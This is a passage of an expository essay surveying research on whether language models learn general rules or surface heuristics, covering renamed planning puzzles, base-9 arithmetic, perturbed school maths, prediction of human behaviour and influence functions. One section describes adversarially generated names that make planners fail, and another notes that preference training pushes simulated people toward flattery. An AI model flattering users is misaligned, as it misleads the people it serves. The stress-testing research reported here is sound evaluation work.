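Replacing "pick up" with "attack" takes away a helpful meaning and adds a misleading one. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) disguised the same 300 Blocksworld puzzles in fifteen ways. The accuracy of QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the replacement words, so testing only one disguise could have led to very different conclusions. The model did worst when the new words were already logically related, such as "plant" and "harvest", and better when they had little to do with each other. When the names were random strings, it recognised Blocksworld and reasoned much more briefly.

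The same study found that as QwQ-32B reasons about a puzzle, its internal activity for "attack" becomes more like its activity for the words that mean "pick up" in other disguised versions of the puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues took these activity patterns from late in the model's reasoning and inserted them early in its work on new puzzles, which raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%. This suggests that the model uses information in the patterns. The patterns depend more on an action's role in the puzzle than on its name, as one would expect if the model is working with the rules.

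Even good planners fail when the names in a problem are chosen to cause trouble. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent such names and used a solver to confirm that every problem remained solvable. In one task, an agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 83% of the time with ordinary names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the invented names. When asked what each invented name stood for, it guessed most of them correctly, and it planned well again when its own translations replaced the invented names. The model could therefore work out the rules and follow them, but often failed to do both at once. The 14% reflects a bad case rather than a typical one, because the researchers selected names that cause failures.

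Renaming the terms in games' rules lowered performance only slightly in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), which tested whether models could work out what happens several moves ahead in 35 games. Random strings did the least harm, unlike in the tests of o1-preview. Numbered placeholders such as "term1" and "term2" did more harm, perhaps because they are easy to confuse. No kind of renaming seems to leave every model's performance unchanged.

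The amount of renaming also matters. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems while keeping the shortest solutions the same. A language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary terms to 40.0% when all of them were new. It never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions. Since the problems hadn't changed, the renaming must have caused the 27.5-point drop.

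### Evidence about planning and making

In Dooyeweerd's scheme, planning and making belong to the formative aspect. Blocksworld captures a central part of this aspect, putting steps in an order that makes each one possible. The hand must clear a block before lifting it, just as a builder lays foundations before walls. The results on new problems suggest that the best models have a fairly general method for ordering steps.

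However, these tests include the laws of their small world in the prompt, so they show whether a model can plan with rules it has just read, not whether it has learned from documents what real actions do. A carpenter knows that glue needs time to dry and that wood splits if a screw goes in too near the end. A planning problem like these would either include both facts in the prompt or leave them out of its small world. To test what a model has learned about making things, researchers would have to choose unfamiliar objects for which such facts still matter, and leave the facts out of the prompt.

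The tests also accept any plan that reaches the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solves Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. This always works but can take many unnecessary steps. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan.

These scores can't test Basden's prediction about earlier and later aspects on their own, because that would take matched questions about other aspects.

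### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a condition that people normally take for granted, rather than the names of things, and called the results counterfactual tasks. In base 9, for example, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, one adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is nine again, so the answer is 100. In base 10 it is 89.

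Wu and colleagues devised eleven kinds of task. One used a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from one instead of zero. In another, the models had to judge whether a chess opening was legal if the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

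The study included two useful controls. The first was a simple question to check that a model had understood the new condition, such as which number comes next in base 9. The second was a choice of bases meant to keep the difficulty similar. A calculation shows that this worked well as far as carrying is concerned. In base b, the share of digit pairs that add up without a carry is (b + 1)/2b, which is 55.6% in base 9, 55% in base 10 and 53.1% in base 16. Carrying is therefore about equally common in all of them. (A single problem can still differ, since 27 + 62 needs two carries in base 9 and none in base 10.)

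A drop in accuracy from base 10 to base 9 shows only that a model's method doesn't transfer fully to other bases. The model may still have learned the law of ordinary addition. A mechanical adding machine, for example, gets every decimal sum right but can't add in base 9, because its wheels have ten teeth. Base 9 also appears in the training corpus, though much less often than base 10, so if a model did well in base 9, practice could explain part of its success.

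*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) objects that "counterfactual" is a misleading name for such tasks. Changing the number base requires a model to calculate under a new condition, but a strict counterfactual also requires it to infer something hidden from what actually happened. Suppose that three full boxes of ten pencils and some loose ones make 35 pencils. To find how many there would have been if each box held nine, one must first work out that five were loose, and then calculate 3 × 9 + 5 = 32. GPT-4o correctly answered 93.1% of school-level problems when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it also had to infer a hidden fact. The second kind of problem needs an extra step, so difficulty explains at least part of the gap.

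The scores from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest because developers had not trained the tested models to reason at length. Such training made a large difference on renamed planning problems.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

Other studies alter familiar problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 of them into templates. A template keeps a problem's structure and solution steps but lets the names, numbers and other details vary (*LPDS*, 2026). A problem about Anna buying 4 pens for 3 euros each could become one about Omar buying 7 notebooks for 2 euros each. Changing the names affected the models' scores less than changing the numbers. Scores fell as problems got longer, and fell significantly when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

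*GSM-Plus* (2024) made eight kinds of change, including extra sentences and questions that a model should challenge instead of simply answering.

These changes aren't all equally good tests. New names leave the work the same, so the small effect they had is evidence against simple recall of the original text. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a longer problem has more steps, so a drop in accuracy could come from the added difficulty. An irrelevant sentence tests something else. Textbook problems rarely contain numbers that aren't needed, as pupils quickly learn, and a model that uses every number may be following this pattern and still be able to do the mathematics.

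*Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) presents some evidence that weak arithmetic contributes to the drop. A small model scored 15.3% on the original problems and 8.5% on the altered ones, a relative fall of 44.4%. After extra training in arithmetic, the same kind of model scored 22.0% and 16.3%, a relative fall of 25.9%. But the fall in percentage points shrank only from 6.8 to 5.7, so most of the relative improvement comes from the higher starting score.

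Stronger models cope with most of these changes. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B exceeded 85% on most types of alteration but were noticeably weaker on the questions that call for a challenge. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems used in *GSM-Symbolic*. Only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the problems contained distracting material. The early results were real, but they described particular models and don't support a general claim that language models can't separate a problem from its wording.

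Letting a model write code doesn't necessarily help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared one model's answers from written reasoning with answers from programs it wrote, and found that the code-based method coped worst with changes to the problems. A computer runs a program exactly as written, so running it won't correct a mistake in how the model interpreted the question.

### Controls for a better test

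Most of these weaknesses have a remedy. Researchers can use several sets of new words, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did, and look for signs that a model has recognised the original problem. They can also ask a simple question about the changed condition to check whether the model has understood it. Presenting the same situation in more than one format, such as a list of pieces and their squares as well as a line of chess notation, helps to distinguish misreading the situation from misapplying a rule. Researchers should score unfinished answers separately and test each model both with plenty of room to reason and with little. They should also give the same test to people who know the rules, to measure how much harder the unfamiliar problems are for them.

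The most important control is to match the difficulty. For chess, Pleiss and colleagues suggest using rare but reachable positions with the same amount of material and number of legal moves as common ones. Researchers could match difficulty even more closely by taking common positions, removing the right to castle, and swapping left and right, so that the starting row "rnbqkbnr" becomes "rnbkqbnr". Every legal move on the original board then has an equally good legal mirror image, but the reflected positions and their descriptions would be rare in the corpus. If Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves on half of the mirrored boards, harder positions could not be the reason. If its error rate stayed near 0.2%, it probably failed on the random-placement boards because they were harder, and not just because they were new.

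## Predicting how people behave

Unlike chess, social life has no universal rules against which a tester can check a model's answers. This makes it the hardest domain in which to tell whether the model has learned a law, a heuristic or a pattern in the wording.

Part of the difficulty is that documents are social acts. A letter of apology is itself an apology, so a model that learns how such letters usually go has learned a pattern in social life as well as a pattern in wording. A planet's motion, by contrast, doesn't depend on how astronomers write about it.

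What people write about behaviour can also differ from what they do. In surveys, people tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that internet text reflects what people say there rather than what they do elsewhere. They cite work which found that language models assume people are more rational than they are.

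Social patterns also change over time and from place to place. Most pharmacists in the US used to be men, but about 60% are now women. A model that relied on older documents would therefore be wrong about pharmacists today, although a physics book of the same age would still give the right orbit for Mars.

A social law can therefore be, at most, a compact rule for predicting what share of a population will do something, rather than what each person will do. The rule would also predict how that share changes with circumstances, including ones nobody has written about.

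### Seventy survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show one group a message, such as one about vaccines, and then ask everyone the same questions. The treatment effect is the difference between that group's average answer and that of a control group that didn't see the message.

Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested whether GPT-4 could predict how experimental treatments change people's answers. They used 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. The experiments included 476 treatments, according to Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025). GPT-4 received a description of a person and the text of the experiment, and predicted that person's answers. The researchers combined its predictions across many simulated people and several prompt wordings,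 then compared the predicted effects with the measured ones.

The correlation was 0.85, about as good as human experts' predictions. Each experiment had a limited number of participants, so the measured effects are partly due to chance. Anthis and colleagues report that adjusting for this raises the correlation to 0.91. (They also describe this result as 91% of the variation in effects, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to 83%.) For the unpublished experiments alone, the adjusted correlation was 0.94.

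The results of the unpublished experiments could not have been in GPT-4's training data. If the model had succeeded by recalling published results, the correlation should have dropped when the published experiments were left out, and it didn't. But a new experiment can closely resemble old ones. A model could do well by knowing which kinds of message usually persuade Americans. It would then be using a heuristic that works for experiments like these 70 but may not work for others.

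Other results suggest that GPT-4's predictive range is limited. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings. It was also poor at predicting how effects differ between groups such as men and women. Nature published a later version of the study in 2026. In a commentary on it, the economist Steve Bickley warns that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding their behaviour.

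In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and 119 human experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

### Right order, wrong size

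A correlation shows whether larger predictions go with larger effects, but not whether the predictions are the right size. If four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 3, 6, 9 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is three times too large. Predictions of 11, 12, 13 and 14 would also give a correlation of 1. A campaign could safely use either set of predictions to pick the best message, but not to decide whether that message is worth its cost.

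Effects tend to be larger in simulated experiments than in people. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 156 psychological experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were about two to three times as large as in people on the Fisher Z scale. At that ratio, a correlation of 0.2 in people would be between 0.38 and 0.54 in the simulation. The models were less successful on socially sensitive topics.

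One likely reason for the exaggeration is that simulated people are too alike. Psychologists usually standardise an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much individuals vary. If a message moves the average answer by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale and people's answers have an SD of 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.2. If the simulated answers move by the same 0.3 points but have an SD of only 0.5, the standardised effect is 0.6.

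### Economic trials with results still to come

Economists often register a public plan before they run a trial. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models such plans and asked them to forecast the effects without simulating participants. She used only papers whose results first appeared after the tested model's cutoff, and the models could not search the web.

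The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect. Most effects in economics are small, so Vivalt compared the forecasts with always predicting zero and with always predicting the average effect in the other papers.

| Method | Average squared error | After removing chance variation in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
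| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column covers only the 538 effects for which Vivalt had the necessary information. On these, Astra's error is less than half that of the better simple rule, so its forecasts depend on more than knowing that most effects are small and positive.

The forecasts were also close in size to the reported effects. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no general exaggeration. Asking a model for an expert's forecast may therefore avoid much of the exaggeration that comes from asking it to play the participants. The models also gave a range for each effect, meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did. The ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

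The models probably did not recall the results, although Vivalt accepts that some could have reached the training data early. A more plausible explanation is that the plans contain hints, since researchers design trials around the effects they expect and a plan can include results from a pilot. Vivalt found that forecasts were better for longer plans. The models may have used the extra detail about the intervention, or they may have picked up the researchers' expectations. One could test this by removing every statement of what the researchers expect and asking for the forecasts again.

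A new trial can also test a familiar idea. Vivalt's collection includes studies of school phone bans and of restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. People had written a lot about both policies before the results came out.

*Simulating Public Opinion* describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes of 319 published field experiments and was right about 78% of the time. It was less accurate on studies about gender and those outside Western countries, which gives less reason for confidence outside familiar settings. Some of the published results may also have been in GPT-4's training data.

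### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions followed by everything one participant saw and did. Centaur was trained to predict only the participants' choices, not the rest of the transcript.

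Binz and colleagues tested the model first on people and then on experiments that were not in its training data. One of these experiments was a new version of the two-step task. In the usual version, participants choose a spaceship and look for treasure on the planet it takes them to. Each spaceship normally goes to one planet but sometimes goes to another. Suppose someone finds treasure after an unusual flight. A person who just repeats what worked will choose the same spaceship again, while a person who thinks about the route will choose the other one, because it normally goes to the planet with the treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, a change of wording much like the disguises in the planning tests.

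Another experiment, Maggie's farm, added a third option to a task that had offered two in training. The last experiment used logical reasoning problems based on the admission test for American law schools. The table converts the paper's average penalties into a typical probability for the choice a person made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
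| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur did best in every test, good evidence that it had learned more than the particular transcripts in its training data. But a model that does better than Llama may still predict poorly, as the last row shows. Questions in the law school test normally have five options, so if this experiment kept that format, giving each option a 20% probability would have done as well as Centaur.

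The researchers also used Centaur to simulate participants by feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In the two-step task, some simulated participants repeated what had worked, some took the route into account, and some did a bit of both, as people do. In another test, from a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, so its success was specific to human behaviour.

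Most of this evidence concerns how individuals learn and decide, not how they treat one another. Binz and colleagues say they want to add more social psychology and economic games to their training data. They also acknowledge that the data come mainly from people in rich Western countries.

### An instruction to press J

If Centaur predicts choices by working out what a task requires, removing the instructions should make its predictions much worse. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had been most successful. In separate tests, they removed the instructions, kept only the list of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". With no instructions or the misleading order, Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised psychological models on all four tasks.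 With only the list of choices, it did so on two.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. For example, a list of choices may show that someone tends to repeat the previous answer. They add that Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it was using some of the information they had removed from the altered versions.

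The order to press J is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the prompt still showed a participant choosing freely between the options. Anyone who saw a person ignore an order twenty times would stop expecting them to obey it, and Centaur was trained to predict what people do. Its prediction for the first choice, before the participant had disobeyed, would be more informative. An even better test would give real people altered instructions and check whether Centaur's predictions change as their behaviour does.

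The result for the bare lists is harder to explain away, but it also shows a weakness in the comparison. Binz and colleagues fitted each psychological model with one set of values for all participants, so it could not adjust to a person with an unusual habit of repeating answers, whereas Centaur could pick up the habit from the prompt. Centaur could therefore beat these models without using any information about the task, so its lead over them is weak evidence that it has learned how people think.

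More generally, critics complain that Centaur is not a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it would probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not, and calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point about the two-step task, where Centaur reproduces people's mixture of strategies without an explicit mechanism for thinking about the route. However, Othello-GPT had no built-in board either, yet it learned an internal record of one during training. Probes and edits could test whether Centaur represents the route.

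Critics found that Centaur recalled too many digits and responded faster than humans can (Science, 2025). People's limited memory is well known, and a model with a general account of human behaviour should include it.

### Simulated people

Some researchers want to predict individuals. Anthis and colleagues describe a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each interview to GPT-4o and asked it to answer a large social survey as that person would. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and did not always give the same answers. GPT-4o matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own two weeks later.

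Anthis and colleagues warn that this figure has no clear baseline, because giving the most common answers does much better than chance. Suppose that people repeat 80% of their own answers, so that a simulation scoring 85% matches 68% of their answers (85% of 80%). If an average of 60% of people choose the most common answer to each question, a system that gives everyone that answer, without information about any individual, scores 75% (60/80). The interviews would then have raised the share of matching answers by eight percentage points, from the 60% possible with general knowledge to 68%.

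Giving the most common answer also makes simulated populations too uniform. If 60% of a group would answer yes and 40% no, a model that answers yes for each person makes the best guess every time but describes a group in which everyone agrees. The effect can be large, as in a game where two players each pick a whole number from 11 to 20. Each player gets that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the other player. Someone who expects the opponent to pick 20 should pick 19, someone who expects 19 should pick 18, and so on. In a study that Anthis and colleagues cite, people picked a wide range of numbers with a median of 17, while language models almost always picked 19 or 20.

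Nicole Meister of Stanford University and her colleagues found that models gave more realistic variation when asked how a whole group's answers would be distributed, or to answer for thirty people at once. The results improved again when the prompt included the group's answers to a related question. This worked better for opinions than for tastes. Someone who dislikes self-driving cars may well distrust other technology, but liking war books does little to predict whether a person likes mysteries. So models have more information about how people vary than their individual answers show, at least where opinions are related.

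Language models may also overstate how closely people's opinions and traits are linked. Anthis and colleagues cite studies of personality questionnaires in which the models reproduced the broad patterns but not the answers to individual questions. Correlations between personality traits were much stronger in the simulations than in people. This would make sense if the models had learned the types of person that writers describe, since fictional characters are usually more consistent than real people.

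Further training after a model has learned from its corpus also distorts its predictions of how people behave. GPT-4 acts more trustingly than people do in experimental games, possibly because its developers trained it to be agreeable. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) examines chatroom conversations between simulated people with different social roles, and warns that training on users' preferences reinforces flattery and a positive tone. Errors caused by this later training are weak evidence of what the model learned from its corpus.

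Errors are also larger for some groups than for others. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that models overrepresent the opinions of wealthy, young, politically liberal people in Western countries. Describing someone only as "a 40-year-old Hispanic man" can make the errors worse by inviting a stereotype. Park and colleagues' long interviews reduced the largest differences in accuracy between groups, which suggests that details about a person can partly make up for what the training data lacks.

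Language models also have trouble accounting for relations between people. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) finds that when models simulate who is likely to believe misinformation, they give too much weight to people's attitudes and neglect their social networks. People write down their attitudes far more often than they describe who they talk to and how often, so a gap in the training data may partly explain this.

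Better training reduces some of these weaknesses. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training, their best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with human answers. Like Centaur, it learned from records of participants' choices, which few ordinary documents contain.

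### Stories about false beliefs

Predicting someone's behaviour often requires knowing what that person believes. Psychologists test this skill with stories. In one, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a bag while she is gone. Readers must predict where Anna will look first. The correct answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know that the keys have moved.

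Anthis and colleagues cite studies in which language models performed as well as people on tests of inferring others' mental states. But stories like Anna's follow a standard pattern, and a model could answer correctly by always naming the first hiding place. A small change to the story would expose this shortcut. If Anna watches through a glass door as Ben moves the keys, she will look in the bag, but a model using the shortcut would still answer "the drawer".

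Even a model that handles such changes may not predict real choices well. The game with numbers from 11 to 20 also depends on what each player expects the other to think, and the models' choices in it differed greatly from people's. Unlike a story with one correct answer, a game requires knowing how far real people carry this kind of reasoning.

### A social law or an average of opinion

Suppose nine in ten people say they would give more to a charity that told them exactly how it spent their money, but when a charity does this, donations stay the same. A model that averages what people write would have predicted an increase, while one that had learned how people actually give might not have.

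Cases where common belief is wrong are therefore the most useful, provided the results aren't in the training data. Once researchers publish a surprising result, other writers repeat it, and a model can get it right by recall. Hewitt and colleagues' high correlation is inconclusive because it could come mainly from experiments that turned out as most people would expect. A more informative test would use only the unpublished experiments that human forecasters got wrong. If the model's errors went in the same direction as theirs, it would probably be relying on the same common beliefs.

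*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested whether models could predict how much support for climate action people in 125 countries think there is around them. These perceptions can differ from how many people are actually willing to contribute. When the researchers added the actual willingness to the prompt, the predictions of Claude and Llama improved, but those of GPT and Gemini got worse because these two models gave it too much weight, as if people knew what their neighbours thought.

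Another test is to predict the behaviour of populations that appear in few documents. A model that has learned a general rule about how people respond to a fine or a favour should be able to apply it to these populations once it has the relevant facts, such as the size of the fine relative to local wages. Researchers could put these facts in the prompt and compare the model's forecasts with those of residents and of outside experts who read the same facts. If residents did much better than the model and the experts, the other two would probably be missing unwritten norms, the kind that Collins says one learns only by living among people. If the experts did well and the model didn't, the model would lack a rule that people can apply from a written description.

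The evidence on situations nobody has faced before is mixed. Kozlowski and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 whose training data ended in October 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Anthis and colleagues, its simulated liberals and conservatives took the same sides on lockdowns, masks and vaccine mandates as real ones did. GPT-3 can't have read about those disputes, but it could have applied a fairly general rule learned from older disputes about government power. However, the study covers only one event in one country, and its designers knew the outcome.

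Brand and colleagues had much less success with new products. Even after fine-tuning on what people would pay for ordinary toothpaste flavours, their models were poor at predicting what people would pay for flavours that no shop sells. Millions of documents cover American political disputes, but few people have written about what they would pay for unusual toothpaste. The difference in results is more consistent with the models having learned a heuristic that works near well-documented cases than a general law of human preferences.

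A model that can predict how an effect varies with circumstances is closer to having learned a law than one that knows only the average effect. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, the models reproduced only 46% to 63% of interaction effects, in which one factor changes the influence of another. In a demanding test, a model would have to predict a whole curve before anyone ran the trial. For example, it could forecast how many people will return library books late if a town charges no fine, ten cents, one dollar or ten dollars a day. A small fine might even increase lateness, if people treat it as a fair price for keeping the book. A model is unlikely to predict correctly where the curve turns, and how the turning point moves in a poorer town, just by averaging written opinion.

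## Tracing answers to documents and internal computations

Test scores are indirect evidence of how a model produces its answers. Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer, either by estimating which training documents made it more likely or by tracing the calculation inside the network. Both methods require the model's parameters, and the first also requires its training data, so most of this work uses small models, open models, or models that the researchers' own company built.

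### How influence functions work

The surest way to find out whether a document affected an answer is to retrain the model without it. That would take a separate training run for every document, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues adapted this technique to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

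An average is about the simplest model one can fit to data. Suppose ten numbers average 5, and one of them is 14. Without the 14, the other nine average 4. An influence function approximates this result without recalculating the average. The 14 is 9 above the average and has a weight of one tenth, so the function estimates that removing it would lower the average by 0.9, to 4.1.

For a language model, the calculation has four steps:

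1. Work out how a small change in each parameter would change the log-probability of the answer.
2. Work out how training on the document pushes each parameter.
3. Scale down each push according to how strongly the rest of the training data resists it.
4. Multiply each scaled push by its effect on the answer, and add up the results.

In symbols, the influence is gₐᵀH⁻¹g_d, where gₐ and g_d are the lists from the first two steps and H, called the Hessian, records the resistance. Suppose a model has only two parameters. Raising the first by one unit would raise the answer's log-probability by 2, and raising the second by one unit would raise it by 1. Document A pushes only the first parameter up and document B only the second, each by one unit. If the resistance is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, A scores 2/4 = 0.5 and B scores 1/1 = 1. Without the third step, A would have scored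 2 and ranked above B.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats layers as independent and describes each layer with much smaller tables. They apply it only to the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and leave out attention, which moves information between positions.

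A deeper problem is that the formula assumes the network is fully trained and would change only slightly without the document. Grosse and colleagues accept that the estimates poorly match the results of retraining, and interpret them as the effect of a small adjustment near the final parameters. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations of a network, such as grokking. So it may miss the training examples that led a network to replace stored answers to sums with a rule.

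The results still differ with model size. One question asked how many hair clips Natalia sold in two months. One highly ranked passage for a model with 810 million parameters came from a lawsuit about clips on an elevator cable, while one for the 52-billion-parameter model was a worked calculation of how many friends people have on average. Larger models also drew more on English documents when answering in Korean or Turkish.

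A document had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. This fits the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn to answer questions about B with A.

### Facts and worked mathematics

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to compare how two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, answer factual questions and solve simple mathematics. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones, for which it wrote out the steps. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both calculated the slope of a line through two points.

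The researchers ranked a sample of 5 million documents, containing 2.5 billion tokens, because ranking every training document for a single question would have taken about as much computation as training the model. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For mathematics, they also counted cases where separate documents contained all the steps. In a blog post about the study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) explain that the percentages cover only questions the models answered correctly.

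| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 7% represents two questions. One of them needed 5 − 3 = 2, which appeared in a document that was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so that document was probably influential for some reason other than containing this sum. A search of part of the sample found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions outside the top 500, so the answers weren't missing from the sample.

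The influential documents for slope questions included formulas and short programs, such as a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of code, appeared among the most influential more than ten times as often as expected by chance.

The researchers also compared the scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. The correlation was typically about 0.9 when two questions used the same steps and layout with different numbers. For pairs of factual questions, it averaged 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. The same documents therefore helped with many slope questions, while each fact depended on different documents.

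### Why a procedure in the documents doesn't prove a law

A model can't find the slope between two points just by recalling a document that works out the slope between other points. If the document helps the model answer, the model has learned something from it that applies to new numbers, but this could be a regularity in text, a heuristic or a law.

The layout of the solution is one thing that carries over between questions. Ruis and colleagues compared two questions on the same mathematical task that shared a step but had solutions laid out differently, and the correlation between their influence scores was only 0.55. For two control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning, it was 0.38. An influence score also covers the whole written solution, including phrases such as "let's multiply the result by 7". A document could raise the score by making those phrases more likely,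 even if the model got the numbers another way.

The models' limits also suggest that they learned something narrower than a law. To reach 80% accuracy on linear equations, the researchers had to use only equations with positive solutions and call the unknown x, because the larger model did worse with y or z. Someone who knows how to solve 3x + 2 = 14 can also solve 3y + 2 = 14.

The rankings could understate the part recall played. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document at a time. If 10,000 documents contain 3 × 7 = 21, removing any one of them changes very little, even if the model is recalling the product. Documents containing a common fact can still rank highly, as the height of Mount Everest appeared in four of the seven most influential documents for that question. But because such documents can also be missed, an answer's absence from the top 500 is weaker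 evidence against recall than its presence is for it.

Ruis and colleagues also raise the possibility that the models rely on rare documents outside the sample. If the corpus had a trillion tokens, the sample would cover 1/400 of it, and an answer found in only ten documents would have a 2.5% chance of appearing in the sample. They argue that this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and that the documents they did find were clearly relevant. I find this convincing for sums like 7 − 4, which must appear in far more than ten documents.

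### Checking influence functions by retraining

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influence functions find the right documents when the experimenter already knows which ones matter. The researchers trained small GPT-2-type models on a full corpus, then trained others without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. If only the models trained on the full corpus learned the fact or pattern, learning it must have depended on the removed sentences.

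For each fact that passed this check, the researchers looked at the ten sentences an influence function ranked highest in a model trained on Wikipedia. Only 19% of these sentences named both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and 66% named just one. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, probably because the method adjusts for the size of each sentence's effect, which gives more weight to a single name in a short sentence.

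Some of the sentences with one name may have influenced the model. A model that often reads about Paris becomes more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. For some less common names, the researchers had also removed the sentences that mentioned only one of the pair. Even so, the result weakens the inference that if the top-ranked documents don't contain an answer, the model didn't use it.

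Grammar gave better results. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the right pattern, compared with at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". But many of the sentences without the pattern were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also shows that "boy" goes with a masculine pronoun. Counting only sentences with the exact pattern would miss this evidence.

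These models were far smaller than Command R, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each one only once, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. Such checks also take a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, reports about 5,700 GPU hours for retraining alone.

### How often a fact or number appears

A simpler method is to count how often something appears in the training corpus and compare the count with the model's accuracy. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues did this for GPT-J, a model whose corpus is public. On some arithmetic tasks, its accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher with the most common tenth of numbers than with the rarest tenth. A year later, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered factual questions much better when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the corpus.

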